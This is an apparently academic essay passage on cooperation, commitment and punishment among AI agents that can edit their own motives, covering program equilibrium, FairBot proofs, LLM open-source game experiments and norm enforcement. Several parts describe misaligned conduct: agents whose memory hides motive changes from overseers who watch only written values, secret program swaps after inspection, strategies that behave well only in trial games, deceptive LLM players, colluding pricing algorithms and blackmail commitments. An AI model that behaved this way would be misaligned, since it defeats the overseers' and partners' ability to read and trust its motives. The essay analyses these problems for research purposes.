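An agent's visible motives can also be misleading when nobody intends to deceive. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this with an AI agent that had a written self-description and memory that persisted between conversations. The original description told the agent to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that told the agent to be concise and decisive and to minimize caveats, and later restored the original.

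While the edited description was in place, the agent received five messages from a user who wanted quick, confident answers, and it decided what to store in memory. The test was five risky decisions with incomplete information, such as whether to approve a slightly odd payment or release an urgent software fix that had received little testing. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several measures. The two most relevant were how strongly the answer showed the decisive style and how well it matched the description in place at the time.

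| Condition | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Restoring the description left the decisive style 3.4 points above where it started, which is 68 percent of the original 5-point rise. Anyone who read only the restored description would have expected a much more careful agent.

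It's less clear that the agent's motives had changed. The restored agent differed from the original only in its memory, so the memory is the likely cause. But one of the user's messages asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. The agent may just have been following that stored request, and it might have done the same if nobody had edited its description. Tallam didn't include a condition to check this. The experiment also used a single small model, a few tasks and an AI judge.

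Tallam then ran a follow-up with two small models from different companies, ten tasks and 240 answers. Instead of using the AI judge, Tallam measured how far each answer's meaning was from a baseline answer, given under the original description with no memory. The edited description and the memory together moved answers away from this baseline. After Tallam restored the original description but kept the memory, 78 percent of that distance remained in one model and 80 percent in the other.

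The follow-up shows that restoring a description doesn't restore the old answers, but it can't show that an old motive survived. The memory it used was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks or to being decisive, and Tallam acknowledges that adding almost any text might have moved the answers by a similar amount. The measure also didn't account for ordinary variation between two answers to the same prompt.

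An agent's behavior can depend on its memory and model weights as well as its written values, but memory and weights are harder for a partner to read. Tallam argues that if overseers watch only the written values, pressure to perform will tend to shift changes into memory and weights. The resulting agents would be much like Samuelson's mimics, which appear cooperative but have different motives, even if no agent intended this.

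Checking the memory once may not be enough either. Chen and colleagues point out that a stored item can sit unused and then affect behavior when the agent retrieves it. They also note that a single successful path proves an attack, while proving a repair requires checking everywhere the bad influence could return. A partner trying to confirm that an agent is sincere has the same problem.

If partners judge agents only by their written values, the cost of deception is very low. Suppose rewriting the file costs an agent 0.01 and half of its partners check nothing else. The effective cost of deception is then 0.02, while the gain from deceiving a cooperator is still 2.

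## Motives written as readable and binding code

A partner who reads an agent's written values learns little if something else controls what the agent does. This problem would disappear if the file containing those values were also the program that chose the agent's actions. Game theorists have studied this case since the 1980s, usually by imagining two people who each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them.

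### Cooperating with exact copies

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Each of two players submits a program that reads the other player's program and then picks an action. The two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could gain by replacing their own.

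One short program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. So mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium, even though the game is played only once and both players would prefer to get 5. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

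A program like this is a commitment device. It binds its owner's actions without changing what the owner wants, so submitting it isn't a motive edit. But a software agent's wants may be lines of code. If its guilt is stored as the number 3 in the program that picks its actions, anyone who reads the program can see the motive, and changing the number is a motive edit.

Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile, because an extra space in one program's file makes both programs defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. With ten equally common versions, each program would meet its own version a tenth of the time and average a payoff of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. A list of approved versions would help, but someone would have to draw it up in advance.

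This would be especially a problem for agents that edit themselves. An agent that fixed a bug in its arithmetic would lose all its partners, even though it was as cooperative as before.

A program could instead simulate the other program to see what it does. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this loop by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulate its opponent playing against it and copy the opponent's move. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a version where this probability is 1 percent. Two such programs eventually stop simulating each other, after about 100 levels on average, and cooperate. A program that always defects gets only 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 against this program.

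### Cooperating because of a proof

Barasz and colleagues describe a program they call FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as its proofs are sound, no opponent can exploit it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each is waiting to prove something that depends on what the other can prove. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95 percent guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

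The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose you can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof. Then, by Löb's theorem, the statement has a proof.

"Both FairBots cooperate" is a statement of this kind. If it had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof, learn that the other would cooperate, and cooperate too, making the statement true. Anyone can prove this implication by reading the code. By Löb's theorem, the statement itself then has a proof, so the FairBots find it and cooperate.

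The theorem's proof is not circular, even though this reasoning looks circular. The proof uses a sentence, Ψ, that refers to itself: "If Ψ has a proof, both FairBots cooperate."

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then the FairBots can prove Ψ, and can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Putting these together gives them a proof that both cooperate.
2. FairBots that find such a proof do cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both FairBots cooperate.
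3. That conclusion is exactly what Ψ states, so the first two steps amount to a proof of Ψ.
4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and it follows from Ψ that both FairBots cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues mostly worked with programs that had unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch and colleagues showed that the result still holds when the programs consider only proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

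Two reciprocators with a guilt of 3 could settle on either cooperating or defecting, but two FairBots always cooperate.

A small change to the rule has the opposite effect. Critch and colleagues also studied CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection." Two CUPODs defect against each other, by the same argument with "defect" in place of "cooperate," even though CUPOD seems nicer than FairBot because it gives opponents the benefit of the doubt and never exploits anyone. Trusting reciprocators did better together than suspicious ones when agents often couldn't see each other's motives, but FairBot, the more suspicious rule, does better when code is fully readable and there is enough time to search for proofs.

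Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when a FairBot meets a CUPOD with the same search limit, FairBot defects and gets 5, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must do opposite things. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

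Proofs give agents much more freedom to edit themselves than exact copying does. FairBots can cooperate even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages. An agent can rewrite any part of itself as long as others can still prove that it will cooperate with them. But others will defect against an agent whose code is too tangled to verify easily, even if it would have cooperated. The time needed to check every possible proof in order also grows exponentially with proof length, although Critch and colleagues point out that programs could try the most promising proofs first.

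FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBots and with copies of itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators to get the payoff of 5. MacIntosh's advice to change one's preferences as little as possible produced the same behavior. This is harsh on harmless agents, but it also stops unconditional cooperators from multiplying until defectors can survive by exploiting them.

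### The code that was read must be the code that runs

None of this works if A can change its program after B has read it. A could submit FairBot and then secretly swap in a program that defects, just as it could delete its guilt after an inspection. B's program has read FairBot and will cooperate, so A gets the 5.

Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version of this. In their terms, a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. If both players can do this and neither randomizes, the only outcomes of program equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the original game. B's program can respond only to what it can observe, so its action stays the same when A makes a hidden change. A can therefore choose its best reply, and so can B, which leads to mutual defection in the Prisoner's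 Dilemma.

Testing a program without reading it has the same weakness. If B only watches how A's program behaves in a set of trial games, A can submit one that cooperates in those games and defects in all others. The tests protect B only if A's program can't distinguish the real game from a trial.

A swap does less damage if B sometimes catches it. If B's program defects whenever it detects a swap in time, A gains by swapping only if B catches fewer than half of the swaps. The same threshold applies to an agent with partly hidden motives.

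It also matters who might make the swap. An owner who still wants the 5 has an obvious reason to make it, but an agent has no such reason if its code contains real guilt about betraying B and it judges the future by its present motives. That guilt doesn't protect B, though, if an owner can rewrite the agent from outside. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by having a computer run the programs exactly as the players submitted them. The players then have to trust whoever controls the computer, much as parties to a contract have to trust the court.

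### Seeing part of the code

Agents may know something about each other's code without knowing all of it. To study this, Duclaux and colleagues used eight programs: FairBot, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and four programs that simulate how their opponent would treat simpler programs. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs: 3 for exploiting, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited.

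The researchers began with fully visible code. They simulated replicator dynamics, in which programs that earn more than average become more common, from many random starting populations. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every population reached full cooperation. In some, only FairBot survived, but in most it survived alongside unconditional cooperators and a program that copies how its opponent treats unconditional cooperators. When the researchers added two more programs, 97.5 percent of the populations still reached full cooperation.

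They then hid part of the information. Instead of reading its opponent's code, each program received a list of probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing. It cooperated if the programs it would normally cooperate with had a combined probability of at least α, a threshold the paper calls caution. Transparency was the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removed. The researchers tested 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution.

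Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and information based on how similarly the programs behaved, every equilibrium at 47 percent transparency was mutual defection. At 48 percent, there was also a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed less transparency. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 14 percent, or 7 percent when the information was based on how similar the programs' code was. Programs that had to be certain before cooperating needed full transparency.

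Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

These percentages wouldn't carry over to other sets of programs, and they don't measure the probability of seeing a partner's motives. The collection also leaves out a major threat, the occasional cheating that destabilized cooperation in the earlier models of partly visible motives, because each program always makes the same choice in a given situation. The results of a few matchups depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer to that problem, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single clean threshold.

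### Language models that read each other's strategies

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could understand and write programs like these. The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names that hinted at the strategy, and 84 percent when they also scrambled every other name in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but the task was also fairly easy because the opponent's moves never varied.

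In the main experiment, pairs of agents using the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other in ten rounds of the dilemma, with the same payoffs as here. Each pair did this ten times in a row, and each agent could read the other's previous program before writing a new one. The programs could also read each other's current code while they ran. The researchers told some agents just to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped.

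The programs used their opponent's code most at the start and much less later. They also became simpler, because the agents found that variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, worked well. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit others but gained only moderately from it. In a simulation of evolution based on the average payoffs, a population of only honest cooperators was stable, but so was one of only deceivers.

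Cooperation fared worse in a second game, where players collect colored coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own color and loses 2 if its opponent takes that coin. In this game, the agents that simply maximized their payoff took over.

The agents played repeatedly, so they could cooperate without relying on each other's code. The experiment shows that language models can write and analyze strategies, but it's weak evidence that readable code would make them cooperate in a single encounter.

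Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, used strategies written in English instead of code. In each round, one player has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides which choice the strategy of the player with the units implies. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against all nine, including itself.

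Glass assumed that extra units matter less the more a player has, so 30 units are worth 3.43 and 60 are worth 4.11. After playing both roles, two players who share get 6.87 each, and two who don't get 4.11 each. If only one shares, that player gets 3.43 and the other 7.55. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which sharing lowers a player's own payoff by only 0.68 and raises the other's by 3.43.

| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
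|---|---|---:|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with you | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except those who are too generous to others | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never share | 40.43 |

The other four strategies were also conditional, and scored between 52 and 57.

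When Mirror meets Mirror, both sharing and not sharing are consistent with the rule. The language model chose sharing, so its judgment settled the outcome, as Löb's theorem does for FairBots. Two other models made the same choice in 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. Nobody could secretly edit a strategy, because the text that the model read was the strategy it applied.

Yet some conditional cooperators punished each other. The coalition takes from Generous for sharing with defectors, and Chivalry takes from the coalition for taking from Generous. Both reward cooperators and punish defectors, but they differ in how they treat a third party that shares with defectors.

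Glass then modeled how the strategies would spread if players strongly favored those with higher payoffs. From about 80 percent of 2,000 random starting points, the coalition survived along with Mirror and another conditional strategy, while Generous died out. From the rest, Chivalry and Generous survived. Nearly everyone cooperated in both cases, and total welfare differed by only 0.3 percent.

### Readable code can also enforce unfair deals

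Program equilibrium can support unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. Tennenholtz proved that it can support any payoffs the players could get by choosing their actions independently, at random if necessary, as long as each gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends this to outcomes that require a joint lottery, and shows that the result holds even if players are free not to commit. The minimum payoff is the same as for a mental equilibrium, and is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

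Suppose A's program defects 60 percent of the time while B's always cooperates. A averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, and B averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Each program switches to constant defection if it detects that the other player has submitted anything other than the expected program. B would therefore get at most 1 by submitting a different program, so these programs are in equilibrium, just like a pair that always cooperates.

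If the players choose at the same time, the theorem doesn't determine which pair they end up with. But if A can lock in its program before B chooses, B's best option is to accept the 1.2.

### Threats and races to commit

The advantage of committing first is clearest in the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and each can swerve or keep going. Swapping the two lowest payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives a simple version:

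| | Other swerves | Other keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| You keep going | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A edits itself to hate swerving so much that it would rather crash. B reads A's code and swerves, because swerving gets it 1 and crashing gets it 0. A gets 5. B could have done the same to A by editing itself first. So each has a reason to commit first, even before reading the other's code, because an agent that reads first and then responds sensibly ends up swerving.

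If both edit themselves without waiting, they crash. Suppose each decides whether to make the edit without knowing what the other has decided. Two unedited agents both swerve, and an unedited agent that meets an edited one sees the edit in time and swerves. If the other agent makes the edit with probability q, making it is worth 5(1 − q) and not making it is worth q + 3(1 − q). The edit is better whenever q is below two thirds. In the symmetric equilibrium, each edits itself two thirds of the time, and they crash in four out of nine encounters. They average about 1.67 each, compared with 3 if neither had made the edit.

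Edits can also make revenge credible. An agent that visibly wants to retaliate, even at a loss, can deter attackers, but a blackmailer can use the same edit. Suppose A and B have 3 units each. A demands 2 units from B and threatens to destroy all 3 of B's if B refuses, which would lose A 1 unit. If A is selfish, B can ignore the threat, because carrying it out would leave A with 2 units instead of 3. But if A has made itself want to carry out the threat, B does better to hand over the 2 units, leaving A with 5 and B with 1.

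B could protect itself by editing its motives so that it would rather lose everything than give in to blackmail. If A reads B's code before making its own edit, it sees that a threat would gain it nothing and leaves B alone. If A has already made its edit, it carries out the threat, and the two end up with 2 and 0. Refusing blackmail is therefore another commitment that works best when made first.

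B also has to decide what counts as blackmail. A reciprocator makes a kind of threat too, since it will defect against anyone who defects. If B ignored that threat, it would lose a good partner. B could distinguish blackmail by asking whether the threat would leave it worse off than having no arrangement. A reciprocator's defection leaves B with the 1 it would have gotten anyway, while A's blackmail could reduce B's payoff from 3 to 0. But agents may disagree about the right comparison. A could present the program that defects 60 percent of the time as a generous offer, since it gives B 1.2 instead of 1.

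### What might prevent unfair deals and clashes

B could discourage that offer by accepting it only some of the time. If both sides defect whenever B refuses, and B accepts 60 percent of the time, A averages 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.92. A would then do slightly better by proposing equal cooperation, which gives it 3. This works only if A reads B's program before choosing its own. If the two have different ideas of what is fair, some refusals will hurt both.

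When there is no equal split, a lottery can help. Kalai and colleagues describe two players who want an item that only one can have. The one who gets it receives 3 and the other 2, but both get 0 if neither backs down. They sign a contract under which each submits a sealed number, 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the first player gets the item, and otherwise the second does. A player that picks at random averages 2.5 whatever the other does, so the players don't need an outsider to toss a coin. But they have to agree on the same contract, and a player that has already made itself unable to back down has no reason to sign.

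Someone could also limit which commitments are available. Kalai and colleagues suggest designing sets of commitment devices that lead only to efficient or fair outcomes. *Commitment Design* (Xiong 2018) proves that a suitable protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. But Pareto efficiency wouldn't rule out the deal that gives A 4.2 and B 1.2, because any change that helped B would hurt A. A fair protocol would also need a standard of fairness and someone with the authority to impose it.

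Agents without such an authority might give up their options in stages. Conitzer and Oesterheld compare this to nuclear disarmament, in which each side verifiably removes some of its options, then waits for the other to do the same before removing more. The order and size of the steps matter because if A gave up defection entirely in the Prisoner's Dilemma, B could stop disarming, defect and get a payoff of 5. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that agents can always reach cooperation this way if they can also rule out particular ways of randomizing, which software agents could do by taking turns adding lines of code. Without that ability, disarmament sometimes can't succeed, and working out whether it can is computationally hard in general.

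Agents can also clash because they don't know something important about each other, such as how badly a fight would hurt the other side. Revealing this information might prevent the fight, but the other side might exploit it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies devices that disclose private information only under certain conditions, which can depend on the other player's commitments. It gives examples in which these devices make an efficient outcome possible but the ability to reveal information unconditionally does not. Such a device can protect private information only if the other agent is bound by the commitment it displays, so a hidden edit by that agent would defeat the device too.

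## Keeping the motive to punish

In a pair, an agent can respond to a cheat by defecting back, but this works badly in a group. Suppose three players in the public goods game from the first section each put in 10 units and the fourth puts in nothing. If one of the three stops contributing in protest, the cheat loses 4 units, but so does each of the two remaining cooperators. Those two may not be able to tell the protest from free riding, and may stop contributing too.

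A punishment that targets only the cheat avoids this problem. But it also lowers the punisher's payoff, while the whole group benefits if the cheat behaves better afterwards. Each agent would therefore prefer to leave the punishing to someone else, which creates a second dilemma. People often punish anyway because they are angry and don't stop to count what they will lose, but an agent that could edit its motives could delete the anger.

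### Students who paid to punish

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) tested whether people would punish free riders when doing so gained them nothing. In the experiment, 112 students in Zurich played the same four-player public goods game, but with 20 tokens each per round instead of 10 units.

The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in varying order. In the punishment rounds, they saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent. Assigning one point to a person cost the punisher 1 token, but assigning ten cost 30.

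Some students kept the same partners throughout, while others got randomly chosen partners every round. The screen listed the others' contributions in random order, so nobody could build a reputation. Selfish students would never pay for points in this design, and if they all knew that about each other, they would contribute nothing. These are the average contributions, out of 20:

| | All rounds | Final round |
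|---|---:|---:|
| New partners, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New partners, punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same partners, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same partners, punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. Among students who kept the same partners, 82.5 percent contributed everything in the final round with punishment, and 53 percent of the same group contributed nothing in the final round without it.

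In a longer working paper with the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) report how heavily the students punished. With fixed partners, a student who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points. If the other three had each contributed 20 tokens, a student who contributed nothing would have earned 44 and kept about 14 after that punishment, compared with 32 for contributing fully. The three punishers would each have paid about 2 to 4 tokens if they had split the points evenly.

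Fehr and Gächter also found in the working paper that free riding caused strong negative emotions in cooperators, which were stronger the less the free rider contributed. They take this as support for the hypothesis that emotions make threats credible, which they attribute to Jack Hirshleifer and to Robert Frank, whose argument about conscience appeared earlier. The threat of punishment was credible partly because the students couldn't turn off their anger to save tokens.

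### Axelrod's norms game

Twenty rounds are too few to show whether a willingness to punish would last if people who punished less did better. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Galan and Izquierdo later rebuilt his model and tested it much more thoroughly in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005).

The model has 20 agents. Each has a boldness and a vengefulness, both of which can take eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. In each round, every agent gets one chance to defect. Defecting gains it 3 and makes each of the others lose 1. The agent knows the probability S that any given agent will see it defect, and it defects if its boldness is greater than S. S varies randomly from one chance to the next. An agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The punisher loses 2 and the defector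 loses 9.

After four rounds, the agents reproduce. Agents whose payoff is at least one standard deviation above average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below average leave none, and the rest leave one. Mutations occasionally change an agent's boldness or vengefulness.

If everyone is fully vengeful, a defector can expect to lose 19 × 9 × S, or 171S, so defecting is worthwhile only if S is below about 1.8 percent. Selection favors defection up to a slightly higher limit, 2.4 percent, because defecting also lowers competitors' payoffs. Full vengefulness would therefore prevent almost all defection. But an agent that punishes less than the others avoids losing 2 each time it declines to punish, and it enjoys the same protection. Vengefulness therefore tends to decline, boldness then increases, and the norm collapses. Axelrod ran the model five times for 100 generations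 and got three very different outcomes, but concluded that the norm would usually collapse.

Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which an agent that saw a defection and didn't punish it could be punished itself. Each of the other 18 agents saw the lapse with the same probability S, and could accept a loss of 2 to make the lenient agent lose 9. Vengefulness governed both kinds of punishment. This time the norm became established in all five runs, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms could prevent defection if the initial conditions were favorable enough.

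### What happens after a million generations

Galan and Izquierdo ran each version 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Without the metanorm, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had expected. With the metanorm, it was almost always in place after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed too.

The norm fails because it has been so successful. When agents are very timid, they defect only when others are very unlikely to see them. An agent that does see a defection can safely ignore it, because others are just as unlikely to notice that it didn't punish. Lenient agents therefore start to do better than those who punish. During periods without any defections, vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so it can drift downward by chance. By the time an agent defects again, there may be too few punishers left to stop defection from spreading.

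Two changes to the payoffs support this explanation. Raising the temptation to defect from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in almost every run. Agents defected more often and more openly, so others could catch those that failed to punish defectors. But the norm collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo cut the payoffs for punishing a lenient agent and for being punished as lenient to a tenth of Axelrod's values. With Axelrod's payoffs, an agent could gain at most 3 per round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo consider the smaller payoffs more realistic, because people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about it.

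The result also depended on how agents reproduced. When the program repeatedly picked two agents at random and copied the one with the higher payoff, the norm collapsed early and almost never recovered.

For agents that can edit themselves, the most worrying assumption in Axelrod's model is that one number sets both how readily an agent punishes defectors and how readily it punishes agents who let defectors off. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link, because agents could then follow the norm and leave the enforcement to others. Evolution can't break the link in the model, but a self-editing agent could break it in one step. It could keep punishing defectors, which others might notice, and delete only its motive to punish lenient agents.

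### Punishment can enforce almost any rule

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson extended the idea of a metanorm in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). In their solution, agents punish defectors, those who fail to punish defectors, those who fail to punish these non-punishers, and so on without end.

Suppose an agent loses 1 by punishing an offence and 3 by neglecting its duty to punish. Neglecting the duty then leaves it 2 worse off than punishing, whatever the original offence was. The same is true at every later level, where agents must punish those that failed to punish, so no agent gains by neglecting the duty.

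This reasoning doesn't depend on the rule being useful. A group could require every member to burn 1 unit a day, and each member would do it to avoid losing 3. Anagnou and Salge use Boyd and Richerson's result to explain why different groups enforce different customs, and they describe a similar pattern in pricing software. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), sellers' learning algorithms cooperated at customers' expense by keeping prices above the competitive level. When one seller undercut the others, they punished it with a temporary price war. The algorithms settled on different prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

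Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, accept the logic of the endless chain but say it "seems like a mathematical trick." They doubt that people punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on. Their solution needs only a few levels of punishment.

### Why punishing is cheap when offences are rare

A second-order free rider's only advantage over punishers is saving the resources they use to punish. If almost everyone cooperates, and punishers are common enough to make defection unprofitable, the only offences are mistakes, so this advantage is very small.

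In Henrich and Boyd's model, agents that intend to cooperate fail to do so with a small probability e. In a group of N agents, punishing these failures lowers each punisher's payoff by about N × e × k per round, where k is the payoff lost per offence punished. With 20 agents, a 1 percent failure rate and k = 1, the loss is about 0.2. Second-level punishment occurs only when one agent fails to cooperate and another fails to punish it, so it lowers each punisher's payoff by less, about 0.04.

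The model assumes that people mostly copy whoever is most successful but also have some tendency to copy the majority. Copying the majority could preserve cooperation without punishment, but only if that tendency were stronger than the tendency to copy success. Henrich and Boyd think that is very unlikely, because useful new practices could then never spread.

A much weaker tendency to copy the majority is enough to preserve punishment. The share of copying that has to follow the majority is roughly the error rate times the cost of punishing, divided by the target's loss. If mistakes happen 1 percent of the time, punishing costs 1 and the target loses 3, that share is about 0.3 percent. It is even smaller at higher levels, where agents punish those who fail to punish. Once punishment is stable at one level, it makes punishing worthwhile at the level below, and so on down to cooperation.

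An agent that edits its motives purely for material payoff has no such tendency to copy the majority. It would delete its motive to punish if punishing lowered its payoff at all, unless making the edit lowered its payoff by more.

### When one deletion leads to another

Suppose a large population plays the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs, and each agent also watches one other agent. Whenever the agent it watches defects, a punisher gives up 1 unit of its own payoff to lower the defector's by 3. The agents feel no guilt, so only the threat of punishment makes them cooperate.

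If half the agents defect, each punisher loses 0.5 per round on average. If 1 percent defect by mistake, each punisher loses only 0.01. So an agent that loses 2 by deleting its motive to punish recovers the loss in four rounds in the first case but needs 200 rounds in the second.

The saving in the second case is small only because others keep punishing. Let v be the share of agents that punish and p the share that cooperate. Defecting gains an agent 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, for an average of 1 + p. It also brings an expected punishment of 3v. Defecting is therefore worthwhile when

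3v < 1 + p.

While nearly everyone cooperates, the threat works as long as about two thirds of the agents punish. A third of them could delete the motive without any change in how often agents defect. After that, further deletions cause defection to spread until p has fallen to 3v − 1:

| Share that punish | Share that defect | Saving per round from deleting the motive |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01 |
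| 70% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 33% | 100% | 1.00 |

Below the two-thirds mark, each deletion makes the next one more tempting, because the remaining punishers have more offences to punish and each punishment lowers their own payoff. Once they have all deleted the motive, every agent gets 1 per round instead of about 3.

In a small group, an agent might foresee this and keep its motive. Among 100 agents at the two-thirds mark, one more deletion would raise the share of defectors by about 3 percentage points and lower the average payoff by about 0.09, which is more than the 0.01 or 0.02 the agent would save. Among 10,000 agents, it would lose only about 0.0009, so it would gain by deleting its motive. Even a small group could pass the mark if several agents deleted their motives at once, or if they couldn't tell how many others already had.

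As with guilt, an agent that only dislikes feeling angry will delete the anger, while one that wants cheaters to lose out may keep it. An agent that punishes only to avoid punishment from others will stop once nobody can tell whether it punishes.

Even an agent that sincerely wants to punish might delete that motive to save memory, which is one of Omohundro's exceptions to his claim that agents will preserve their goals. In a group where offences are very rare, the motive could look like an unused part of a goal that takes a lot of memory to store.

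### Whether a metanorm can target the deletion

Under an ordinary metanorm, agents punish anyone who ignores an offence. If an agent saves 1 by ignoring an offence and loses 3 when a willing punisher notices, the metanorm works as long as such punishers notice more than a third of the time. This threshold is the same whether offences are common or rare, because both the saving and the penalty occur only when there is an offence.

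When defections are rare, though, it takes longer to detect that an agent has deleted its motive to punish. If 1 percent of agents defect, such an agent will go 100 rounds on average before it sees a defection it should have punished. Many other agents could delete their motives during that time, leaving few to punish the first agent when it fails to punish.

Agents could avoid the delay by inspecting each other's motives and penalizing deletion. Over 1,000 rounds with a 1 percent offence rate, deleting the motive to punish saves an agent 10 units. If inspectors catch half of all deletions, the penalty must exceed 20 units to deter deletion. That is far more than the 3 units an agent loses for cheating someone, even though the deletion may not have harmed anyone yet.

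Inspection also undermines Henrich and Boyd's solution. Punishers lose little in their model because their payoff falls only when another agent violates a norm, while inspectors lose some payoff every time they inspect. If inspecting another agent lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.05 per round, the loss is five times that from the punishing it protects. Agents would then have a stronger reason to delete the motive to inspect than to delete the motive to punish.

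One way around this might be a single motive to punish defectors and anyone who lacks this same motive. An agent couldn't safely delete the part about inspections, because others would punish it for that too. Every level of punishment would then be enforced, much as in Boyd and Richerson's endless chain. But agents with slightly different versions of the motive might punish each other, a weakness shared by programs that cooperate only with exact copies. The motive could also trap a group in a harmful norm, because an agent that concluded the norm was bad couldn't stop enforcing it without being punished.

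### Valuing the norm for itself

Inspection would matter less if agents punished because they had internalized the norm. Psychologists and economists say someone has internalized a norm when they follow it as an end in itself, and not just to avoid punishment or gain something else.

Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson simulated how this capacity could evolve in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norm Internalization* (2017). Individuals in their models decide whether to join collective work and whether to punish free riders. They choose the option with the highest utility, which at first depends only on material payoff. Over generations, they can evolve to give weight to the group's norms as well.

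Internalization evolved under a wide range of conditions. It evolved much more easily, and changed behavior more, when groups promoted punishing free riders. Promoting only participation in the collective work had little effect. Most individuals ended up with an intermediate degree of internalization. In some cases, a few individuals were "oversocialized" and would make extreme sacrifices for the group, and a few others were "undersocialized" and ignored norms entirely.

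The worked example suggests one reason promoting punishment might be more effective than promoting cooperation. When 1 percent of agents defect, an agent that values punishing for its own sake loses only 0.01 per round, so selection only weakly disfavors it, but an agent that values cooperating for its own sake loses up to 2 per round if nobody punishes defectors, so selfish agents soon outcompete it.

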